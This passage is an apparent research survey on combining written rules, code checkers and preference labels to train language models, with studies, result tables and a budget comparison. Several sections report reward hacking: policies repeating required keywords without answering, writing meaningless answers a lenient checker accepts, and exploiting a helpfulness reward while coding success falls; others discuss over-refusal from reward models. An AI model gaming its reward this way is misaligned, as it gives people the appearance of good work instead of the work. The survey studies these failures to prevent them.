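Models trained on a greater variety of instructions did better on kinds they had not seen. Training with up to five or six instructions per prompt also worked better than training with up to three, although the test prompts never contained more than three. Models did worse when the numbers in the training instructions differed from those in the test, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences instead of 1 to 20. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the exact test range, and often better.

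When Pyatkin and colleagues left out all training instructions about letter case or format, the IFEval score stayed at about 90. Leaving out instructions about length or keywords lowered it the most. This is partly because the starting model already followed 94% of format instructions but only 69% of length instructions. A developer who can write only a few rules should probably start with the model's most common mistakes.

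The same code checks can also produce preference pairs. Pyatkin and colleagues paired replies that followed every instruction with replies that broke at least one, and trained a model on these pairs with DPO. They also trained the same starting model on the same prompts with GRPO, using the checks directly as the reward. On IFEval, which tests familiar instructions, DPO scored 79.7 and GRPO scored 89.7. On IFBench, which tests new ones, the scores were 29.3 and 30.6, a difference of about four prompts out of 300, too small to show an advantage for GRPO.

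The fall in general answers shows how training can go wrong when the rules cover only part of what people want. In one example, a user asked about the best price for flowers and required certain words in the answer. The trained model repeated those words over and over and never answered the question.

To prevent this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model trained on preferences. If $V$ is the reward from the code checks and $S$ the reward model's score, the total is

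$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7, \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7, \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0. \end{cases}$$

Suppose following an instruction earns a reward of 1. A good reply that follows it gets 2, a bad reply that follows it gets 0.5, and a reply that ignores it gets 0 however good it is. Training with this combined reward recovered 10.3 of the 12.2 points lost on general answers, but kept only 4.5 of the 19.1 points gained on unseen instructions. Shorter training may explain some of the lost gain, since the combined run's scores come from step 1,100 and a typical run lasted 2,000 steps. Pyatkin and colleagues reported results for only one threshold for $S$, so a better balance may be possible.

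### Weighting rules without labels

A list can also contain rules that are poor guides to what people prefer. Finding them normally takes labelled pairs, which a developer with few labels can hardly spare. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, proposed a test that needs none. They had Llama3-70B rate the replies in about 70,000 pairs against ten safety rules, then calculated the entropy of each rule's ratings:

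$$H = -\sum_z p(z) \log p(z).$$

Here $p(z)$ is the share of replies that received rating $z$. Entropy is zero when every reply gets the same rating and highest when all ratings are equally common. Rules with higher entropy agreed less often with the human choices. The correlation was −0.84 on HH-RLHF and −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF, another collection of safety comparisons.

*ENCORE* gives each rule a weight proportional to $e^{-H/2}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the rule's ratings. A rule with an entropy of 1.5 gets about 61% of the weight of a rule with an entropy of 0.5, so the adjustment is fairly mild. The paper suggests that evenly spread ratings, which have high entropy, resemble guesses. It also proves that fitting the weights to preference labels gives almost no weight to a rule that rates better and worse replies alike.

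That proof concerns uninformative rules, which are not always the rules with high entropy. A rule that gives every good reply the top rating and every bad one the bottom rating is accurate, but it has more entropy than a rule that rates nearly everything the same. The observed correlation also comes from only ten rules in one collection. A developer could use entropy to decide which rules to inspect first, but would still need some labelled pairs before trusting the weights.

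The table shows how reward models trained in different ways performed on the 740 pairs in the safety part of the RewardBench benchmark. "Do Not Answer" is a set of 136 questions that a model should refuse.

| Training of the reward model | Do Not Answer | Harmless requests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference labels, no rules | 80.8 | 60.0 | 82.7 |
| One rule at random | 66.4 | 53.6 | 76.4 |
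| Ten rules, equal weights | 79.4 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| Ten rules, weights from a trained network | 77.2 | 73.6 | 86.0 |
| Ten rules, weights from entropy | 91.9 | 72.4 | 88.5 |

Entropy weights got about 22 more pairs right than equal weights, 17 of them in the Do Not Answer set. Entropy weights also gave the best result with a second base model, but random weights beat equal weights there by about 3 points, so differences of this size may be partly luck. The overall score of 83.1 printed for entropy weights in that test doesn't match the average of its five parts, which is 87.3.

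All the reward models in the table started from Skywork, which other researchers had already trained on preferences, so the results don't favour written rules over preference labels as clearly as they appear to. In Li and colleagues' earlier study of data-adaptive safety rules, a Skywork model of the same size scored 92.7 overall and 96.4 on harmless requests. If the two studies used the same version, or nearly so, every kind of further training in the table made the reward model worse, though the rules did less damage than the preference labels, mainly because they caused less over-refusal.

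### Choosing rules for each case

To choose five of their 100 rules for each pair, Li and colleagues take those with the largest values of

$$|\psi_i(A) - \psi_i(B)| + \gamma \cdot \text{sim}(x, u_i),$$

where $\psi_i$ is the rating under rule $i$, $A$ and $B$ are the two replies, and the second term measures how similar the text of the rule is to the prompt. A rule on which both replies score perfectly cannot help to choose between them, and a rule about sexual harassment is irrelevant to a question about putting out a fire.

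To test the selection, they labelled 1,000 pairs in several ways and trained the Skywork model on each set of labels.

| Source of the labels | Do Not Answer | Harmless requests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.2 | 96.4 | 92.7 |
| The same five random rules for every pair | 77.2 | 96.0 | 92.9 |
| Five random rules for each pair | 79.9 | 95.4 | 93.3 |
| Five rules chosen by GPT-4 | 75.7 | 96.4 | 92.8 |
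| All 100 rules | 81.6 | 95.6 | 93.9 |
| Five rules chosen by the method | 91.2 | 93.2 | 95.1 |

The method scored 1.2 points higher than using all 100 rules, a difference of about nine pairs out of 740. It got 13 more pairs right in the Do Not Answer set but six fewer among harmless requests. Better rule selection therefore made the reward model favour refusal more strongly, which helped on this benchmark because most of its pairs call for refusal.

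Using all 100 rules also worked better than using five random ones, so irrelevant rules did little harm here. This is probably because the method averages the ratings, and one bad rule among 100 barely changes the average. But the program adds penalties up, so a bad rule with a weight of 0.5 subtracts the full 0.5 whenever it applies, however many good rules are on the list.

Selecting the rules needed no human labels but took a lot of computing. To train the small model that selects them, Li and colleagues had Llama3-70B rate six replies to each of about 5,000 prompts on all 100 rules, roughly three million ratings. The method compares two replies, so it can label preference pairs but can't directly supply a penalty for a single reply.

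Li and colleagues trained two small policies with the best reward model. One policy's average score on a safety test rose from 54.2 to 56.8, and the other's rose from 76.7 to 77.4. The researchers trained no policies with the other ways of choosing rules, so it is unknown whether how the rules were chosen made any difference to the policies.

### Code and language models as answer checkers

Even a good rule can do harm if the checker applies it badly. Mathematics is a good setting for testing this because nobody disputes the rule that an answer must be correct, so only the checker varies. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared checkers on 8,000 answers labelled by GPT-4o, after confirming on a sample that its labels almost always matched human labels.

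Three widely used code checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected about 14% of correct ones on average and 22% on the hardest dataset. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a checker rejected 0.028672 when the expected answer was 448/15625, which is the same number. *TinyV* (2025) attributes most wrong rejections to ordinary words in the answer or the reference. These errors become more common as models improve, because the models solve harder problems whose answers can take more forms. On general science questions, one of the checkers rejected 53% of correct answers.

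Huang and colleagues therefore had a small language model recheck the answers that the code rejected. The model accepted about half of the correct ones and, judging by its reported precision, roughly 5% of the wrong ones. Training with both checkers took about a quarter longer than training with the code alone, and it raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3.

They then fine-tuned the small model to be a better checker. It now accepted 62% of the correct answers that the code had rejected, with about the same rate of false acceptances. But training the policy with this more accurate checker gave only 55.6. After about 450 steps, the policy had learned to write meaningless answers that the checker accepted, so the measured reward jumped while the share of truly correct answers fell.

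A checker's accuracy on a fixed set of answers therefore poorly predicts how it will perform in training, and Egashira and colleagues also found this with arithmetic. The type of model may matter more. Huang and colleagues also trained with a checker that gives its verdict directly instead of reasoning first, and its average reward stayed within 0.004 of the average from GPT-4o's verdicts throughout. Gupta and Joshi report that when wrong answers had trivial additions, one of OpenAI's models accepted 6% of them on average and Llama-3-70B accepted 81%. Larger models did not reliably accept fewer wrong answers.

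Published error rates can also make a checker look better than it is. One example is the language-model checker whose error rates in Gupta and Joshi's survey imply a $J$ of 0.50. Those rates come from Cai and colleagues, whose appendix shows that they are shares of all 500 answers (168 wrongly accepted and 81 wrongly rejected). If a share $c$ of the answers was correct, then

$$J = 1 - \frac{0.162}{c} - \frac{0.336}{1-c}.$$

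This is at most 0.04 for any $c$, so the checker could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. The code checker in the same test rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. If 300 of the 500 answers were correct, its $J$ was about 0.83.

### Rules extracted from preference labels

Writing rules by hand takes expertise, so *AutoRule* has a language model derive them from preference data. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before it answers, works out why the preferred reply in each of 256 pairs is better. It then extracts general rules from its own reasoning and merges similar ones, which reduces the list to 1–2% of its original length. During reinforcement learning, a checker decides which rules each reply satisfies. The reward is the reward model's score plus

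$$10 \times (\text{share of rules satisfied}) - 7.5.$$

The researchers also added a condition by hand, so the checker counts a rule as satisfied only if the reply is concise. This condition seems to account for much of the method's success. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each model's answers to the starting model's, and each model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.

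| Reward | Against starting model | Against GPT-4, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 75.9% | 15.1% |
| Reward model and length penalty | 76.1% | 16.2% |
| Reward model, settings tuned to limit length | 75.9% | 16.8% |
| Reward model, extracted rules and conciseness | 77.2% | 21.6% |
| Same, without conciseness | 74.6% | 16.5% |
| Same, without conciseness or rescaling | 75.7% | 14.5% |

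The last two rows use the labels from the paper's table, which differ from its text. If the labels are right, the extracted rules without the conciseness condition gave no advantage over the reward model. An ordinary length penalty didn't produce the 21.6% either, so the rules may help only when something stops the model from satisfying them by writing more. Settling this would require a run in which the checker judged only conciseness.

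When DeepSeek-R1 extracted the rules from its short final justifications instead of its longer reasoning, the win rate against GPT-4 fell from 21.6% to 19.7%. The rules also depended on the preference data. The most distinctive rules from UltraFeedback favour brevity, while some from MT-Bench call for detailed step-by-step explanations. A developer who reuses a list of rules therefore also adopts the preferences of whoever judged the original pairs.

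To test for reward hacking, the researchers trained for two passes through the data instead of one. After step 52, the win rate against the starting model declined with the reward model alone and with the length penalty, but held up with both the extracted rules and the tuned settings. On AlpacaEval 2, the rules kept a lead of about 5 points. Each test used only 128 prompts, which gives a standard error of more than 3 points for a win rate near 20%, so the lead's consistency across tests is better evidence than its size.

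The 256 pairs used to extract the rules are only a small part of the labelled data behind these results. The reward model was trained on about 33,000 pairs, and the main experiments include no run with the rules alone. The researchers also used another 1,024 labelled pairs to check how well the UltraFeedback rules agreed with the recorded preferences.

### Separating the rules from the grader

When a strong language model applies the rules, some of the benefit may come from the model's existing ability to recognize good answers. A fair test would have the same model judge the same replies with and without the written rules.

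Li and colleagues came closest to this. In one version of their experiment, GPT-4 chose the better reply in each pair without any rules, and the resulting reward model scored 93.4. Using Llama3-70B's ratings on all 100 rules gave 93.9, a difference of about four pairs. Written rules therefore added little to a strong model's overall judgement, though they may have helped a weaker model match it. Only the selected rules did clearly better, with a score of 95.1.

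Pyatkin and colleagues' gains on new instructions can't have come from a strong grader, because code checked every reply. The results in *AutoRule* probably didn't either, because its checker, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was the same size as the policy. That checker was also inconsistent, giving its more common answer only about 83% of the time when the researchers repeated each question 100 times with random sampling. They turned the sampling off during training, which makes the verdicts repeatable but not necessarily right. However, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the rules and is much more capable than the policy, so its judgement may have reached the policy through those rules.

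The same is possible with Dynalize, where GLM 5.2 chose which faults to penalise. Baldo and colleagues did not test adding a language model's general score for each reply to the reward. If that worked equally well, the written penalties would be useful mainly because people can read and correct them. OpenAI's tests with graders of four sizes suggest that the grader matters too, since weaker graders led to more over-refusal under the same rules.

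### Qualities that are hard to list

Baldo and colleagues argue that preference-based reward models remain valuable for tasks such as counselling and fiction because they capture qualities that people can recognise but not write down. Written criteria reward only what their authors thought of, and even experts may disagree on how to apply them. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating replies with a shared rubric.

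Their own list for fiction illustrates the difficulty. All 15 penalties describe faults, such as garbled text, an overlong sentimental epilogue, or a sceptical character who is won over at once. A story could avoid all of them and still be dull. Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment gives a rough measure of this kind of gap, since training on code checks alone lowered the model's score on general answers by 12 points.

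Rules about style can also penalise good writing. One of the 15 penalties applies to stories that repeat a line of the prompt as a refrain, which a skilled writer might do deliberately. Such a device becomes a fault when most of a model's stories use it. Baldo and colleagues recognise this, but their checker assesses each reply separately, so it penalises the first "Okay" as heavily as the thousandth. The word-variety term in the Danish parser experiments has a similar limit, because it measures repetition only within each text. A checker that compared each reply with a sample of recent replies could penalise only overuse.

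The usual answer to these objections is to use rules for faults that people can name and a reward model for everything else. The evidence supports this where preference labels are plentiful. Adding penalties to the reward model improved results in both of Baldo and colleagues' tasks, and adding a reward model restored most of the general quality lost through Pyatkin and colleagues' code checks. But the counselling reward model was trained on about 30,000 examples. With only a few hundred, its scores would have been a much less reliable measure of good counselling, and the policy might have exploited its errors sooner. Penalties could then be more useful, because there would be more faults to correct, or less useful, because removing the faults would leave little worth optimising. Baldo and colleagues did not vary the number of labels, so their results can't show which effect is larger.

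## Developers' reports: cost and practice

Organisations that train large models can often afford both rules and preference labels, and some publish how they combined the two. Their reports describe whole training pipelines and are good evidence of what worked well enough to release. But few of their comparisons isolate the effect of the rules or of the preferences, because the data, rewards and order of training often change together.

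### DeepSeek-R1: rules first, preferences last

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with GRPO. The first, R1-Zero, had no preference training. It earned equally weighted rewards for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and general questions.

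For R1, DeepSeek kept rule rewards wherever code could check the answer and used reward models for everything else. After peer review at *Nature*, the company clarified what data it had used, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The table uses figures from the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

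| Task | Prompts | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Match with a reference answer |
| Programming contests | 17,000 | Hidden tests |
| Fixing bugs | 8,000 | Unit tests |
| Science, multiple choice | 22,000 | Correct option |
| Logic puzzles | 15,000 | Automatic check of the answer |
| General helpfulness | 66,000 | Reward model |
| Harmlessness | 12,000 | Reward model |

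DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 preference pairs labelled by its own DeepSeek-V3 model rather than by people. DeepSeek-V3 had to write its own answer before comparing the two candidates. DeepSeek ran the comparison four times for each pair, with the answers in random order so that a bias towards the first or second position would tend to cancel out. It kept only pairs with a clear average preference and made sure preferred and rejected answers were similar in length overall. It trained the safety reward model on 106,000 answers marked safe or unsafe under written guidelines.

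DeepSeek ran the last stage of reinforcement learning for 1,700 steps and used preference rewards only in the final 400. It found that longer training on these rewards could lead to reward hacking. In one run of about 700 steps, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's success on programming problems fell. The published graph has no matching run without the reward model, so some of the fall may have come from training on other kinds of prompt. DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks, partly because retraining them takes computing power and complicates the pipeline.

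*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, offers another reason for the order. It argues that preference rewards became feasible only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust. This is plausible, but testing it would take a run with the order reversed. Comparing the model before and after the final 400 steps would not isolate the effect of the preference rewards, because DeepSeek introduced the general prompts at the same time.

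DeepSeek added another rule-based reward to stop the model from mixing languages. The reward was equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. DeepSeek tested its effect on a 7-billion-parameter model, whose reasoning became steadily more mixed during training without the reward but stayed consistent with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered programming scores. DeepSeek accepted the lower programming scores because the output was easier to read. The drop may have been different in R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

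### Olmo 3: preferences first, rules last

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the training data and code as well as the models. After fine-tuning the models on examples, the institute trained them on preference pairs with DPO and then on automatic rewards with a version of GRPO. DeepSeek used preferences and rules in the opposite order.

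For the reasoning model, code checked the answers to about 80% of the 105,000 prompts used in reinforcement learning. It compared mathematical answers with a reference, ran tests on programs, and, when a prompt had several instructions, rewarded only answers that followed all of them. The rest were general chat prompts, and a language model, Qwen3 32B, scored each answer between 0 and 1.

DeepSeek's experience of reward hacking does not necessarily count against putting preferences first, because DPO gives the policy no reward model to exploit.

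Ettinger and colleagues built the reasoning model's 200,000 preference pairs without a judge. For each prompt, they generated one answer with Qwen3 32B and one with Qwen3 0.6B, and labelled the larger model's answer as the winner. This rule gives every pair a weak label. The labels were probably right most of the time, since the larger model averaged 83.2 on ten benchmarks and the smaller one 35.1.

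Slides in the RLHF Book's *from research to practice* show that this is simpler than an earlier recipe, which used 22 models to write answers and GPT-4o to judge them.

*Olmo 3* also includes a rare comparison of training with preferences, automatic rewards, both and neither. The comparison used the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with one run for each setup.

| Training after fine-tuning | Average of ten benchmarks | Following instructions (IFEval) | AIME 2025 |
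|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 77.9 | 57.6 |
| Preference pairs | 72.7 | 75.9 | 62.7 |
| Automatic rewards | 71.9 | 82.8 | 62.4 |
| Preference pairs, then automatic rewards | 74.1 | 82.3 | 64.2 |

The preference pairs raised the average by 2.6 points and the automatic rewards by 1.8. Together they raised it by 4.0, so each helped even when added to the other. The automatic rewards helped most on instruction following, which they checked directly, while the preference pairs slightly lowered that score. A rule about model size chose the winning answers in the preference pairs, and a language model scored some of the outputs in reinforcement learning, so these results don't compare rules with human preferences.

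Ettinger and colleagues compared several sources of preference labels for the version that answers without reasoning first. A GPT model judged the answers in the third and fourth rows.

| Source of the preference pairs | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Older collection, from Olmo 2 | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and newer models | 55.4 |
| Same, with weak models included and the worst answer as the loser | 57.4 |
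| Larger model against smaller model | 57.6 |
| Last two sources combined | 60.4 |

Using a better judge and better answers did not improve results on its own. Ettinger and colleagues suspect this was because nearly all the answers were now good, which left little contrast within the pairs. Deliberately including bad answers fixed this, and the size rule worked equally well without a judge. Combining the two sources worked better still, although about two thirds of the gain over the size rule alone came from one reasoning benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard.

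Scores on a chat benchmark and a logic benchmark stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 labeled pairs, so the developers treated dataset size as a setting to tune. For a developer with very cheap labels, training rather than money may therefore limit how many are useful.

Like Pyatkin and colleagues, Ettinger and colleagues found that training on checkable instructions alone made general chat worse. Mixing in chat prompts scored by a language model prevented this in the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, but not fully in the 32-billion-parameter model without reasoning. During reinforcement learning, the larger model's AIME 2025 score rose from 23.3 to 57.9, but its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 69.7 to 59.8, even though 29% of the prompts were general chat.

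The final recipe may not be the best one, since Ettinger and colleagues say that reinforcement learning runs were too long and expensive to test every choice of data and algorithm. They worked out the mix of prompts for the smaller reasoning model and reused it for the larger one. They also chose some final versions partly by trying them informally, which may catch problems that benchmarks miss but is hard for others to repeat.

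### Rubrics for research agents in 2026

Fixed rules suit tasks with a definite answer, but an agent that searches the web and writes a report may need different criteria for each question. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes training such agents on rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular query. A language model rates the report from 0 to 4 on each criterion, and the program converts each rating to a score $s_r$ between 0 and 1. If $w_r$ is the importance of criterion $r$, the rubric reward is

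$$R_{\text{rubric}} = \frac{\sum_r w_r s_r}{\sum_r w_r}.$$

The total reward adds smaller amounts for correct format, good citations and sufficient use of search tools. A rubric tailored to the query can cover more of what a good report needs than a fixed list can.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses human preference labels to train a model that writes rubrics. The model earns a reward when its rubric gives the report that people preferred a higher score than the one they rejected. It loses 1 point for an invalid format but gets no bonus for a valid one, and a language model separately rates the rubric's quality. After training, the model can write rubrics for queries that nobody has labelled. This could be a good use of a small number of labels, provided that the rubrics remain accurate on new subjects.

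### What labels and rules cost

Human preference labels take time as well as money. Lambert says that a typical contract delivers data over six weeks, and teams hope to see the model improving by the fourth or fifth week. Developers may have to book annotators for mathematics or programming weeks in advance. A team without experience may see little improvement by the end of the contract, and Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model.

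Computing can cost less than a small preference contract, which Lambert puts at roughly $500,000. DeepSeek estimates that the graphics processors for R1-Zero and R1 cost $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per hour. This estimate covers only graphics processors and excludes the training of the base model. It also excludes the annotators who rewrote examples of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style and checked a language model's attempts to do the same.

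Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model cost $2.75 million, at the same hourly price. Training after the base model took about nine of the 56 days, which would cost roughly $440,000 if all 1,024 processors were in use. That figure includes fine-tuning and repeated runs with different settings, so it is not the cost of the rules alone.

Labels also become less useful when the model changes. Lambert explains that preference data works best when it compares outputs from the model being trained or a closely related one. A developer may therefore need new labels for the next model, but can apply the same rule to any model's output.

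Many new teams avoid these costs by using AI feedback. The best-known early version is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. A language model compares answers against a short list of written principles, and its choices replace human labels for harmlessness. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* calls this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a term that a 2023 paper from Google helped to popularise. The principles are written rules, but they affect training through preference labels rather than penalties. DeepSeek's 66,000 pairs are a later example of AI feedback, based on a general standard of quality instead of a list of principles. Lambert notes that the balance of human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown.

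### One budget, spent three ways

Suppose a developer has $20,000 to improve a chatbot. Lambert does not give a price per comparison, and the studies of rules report testing as a number of labelled outputs, such as OpenAI's 518, not as hours of work. The prices below are therefore assumptions.

| Item | Assumed cost |
|---|---|
| One human comparison, including management | $10 |
| Writing and revising one rule, 8 hours at $100 | $800 |
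| Having a person mark one output against the rules | $4 |
| Language-model use | $2 per million tokens |
| Checking one output against one rule | 1,000 tokens |
| One AI-labelled pair, including writing both answers and judging them four times | 12,000 tokens |
| Share of AI-labelled pairs worth keeping | half |

One plan is to spend the whole budget on human comparisons. A second is to write ten rules, test them on 500 outputs and use them to check 100,000 outputs during training. A third is to collect 66,000 AI-labelled pairs, as DeepSeek did, and test the AI judge against 500 human comparisons. In the second and third plans, any money left over buys more human comparisons for training.

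| Plan | Rules or AI labels | Test set | Human comparisons for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | $0 | $0 | 2,000 |
| Ten rules | $10,000 | $2,000 | 800 |
| AI labels | about $3,200 | $5,000 | about 1,180 |

The rules have to be worth at least 1,200 human labels to justify their cost. Estimates of their worth so far vary widely. On ChemProt, a task that involves classifying chemical interactions, rules were worth about 200 labels, too few to justify the cost. In OpenAI's safety experiment, rules gave a better balance of safety and helpfulness than about 23,500 human ratings, although the ratings were biased towards refusal and the rules relied on an expensive grader.

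The rules are a better investment if the developer trains a second model, because it can reuse them and pay only for testing and checking. That would cost $4,000, the price of 400 labels. If code can do the checking at almost no cost, the total falls to the price of 200 labels.

The price of a human label matters even more. Suppose marking an output always costs 40% as much as comparing two. If comparisons cost $1 each, the first set of rules would have to be worth 10,200 labels to justify its cost. If specialists charge $50 per comparison, it would have to be worth only 400, but writing and testing the rules would use the whole budget. Rules are therefore more attractive in fields where labels require scarce experts, provided those experts can put their judgement into words.

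The AI labels cost as much as about 820 human labels, including the test set. By the exchange rate for weak labels, 66,000 AI labels are worth about 820 human labels if the judge agrees with people about 56% of the time. At 70% agreement, they would be worth about 10,600 human labels, far more than the whole budget could buy. But these estimates assume that the judge's mistakes are random, and its biases do not average out.

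This calculation leaves out delays and the computing costs of training, and assumes that all three plans can start from an existing reward model or policy. Under these assumptions, one person would need 80 hours, or two weeks, to write ten rules. A typical labelling contract takes six weeks.

### When AI labels can replace written rules

Under these assumptions, a competent AI judge is better value than ten hand-written rules for assessing broad qualities such as helpfulness. A judge can consider the whole answer, including qualities that nobody has listed. DeepSeek and the Olmo team used language models as judges for general chat. For mathematics and programming, they used code, which could check correctness directly and gave the policy fewer opportunities to exploit the judge.

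Both teams also needed simple rules to correct their AI labels. Olmo's GPT judge tended to prefer longer answers, and the size rule had the same bias because larger models tended to write longer answers. For chat, the developers discarded pairs in which the answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. This made the model more concise but initially lowered its mathematics scores. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on the filtered pairs performed better than one trained on the unfiltered pairs. A length filter costs almost nothing to run, so developers can use one even if they decide against hand-written penalties.

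AI labels are much less useful when no competent judge exists. In Bodo, the reward model that Ghosal and colleagues tested fell just short of the 56% accuracy needed in this budget. With retrieved examples, it was accurate enough for 66,000 of its labels to be as useful as about 5,400 human ones, if its errors were random. A developer can find out how good a judge is only by comparing its labels with human ones, which may be difficult in a language or specialist field with few qualified annotators. A parser or code check may then be the better choice, even though it covers less.

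Some developers also need reproducible verdicts, for example to explain to a regulator why an answer was penalised. Asking a judge four times, as DeepSeek did, reduces random variation and position bias, but a new version of the judge may still give a different verdict. Checking rules with code avoids this problem. Most of that advantage is lost when a language model checks the rule instead, although a narrow question such as "does the reply contain an apology?" is easier to audit than an overall preference.

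Even when a policy changes often, the difference in cost between updating rules and updating preference data is fairly small. At the prices above, replacing one rule, testing the list again and checking another training run would cost $4,800. Rewriting the judge's principles, relabelling all 66,000 pairs and testing the judge again would cost about $8,200, and relabelling only the affected pairs would cost less. Rules mainly save work afterwards, because a new penalty can take effect in the next training run, while new preference labels usually require the developer to train another reward model first and check that it has learned the change.
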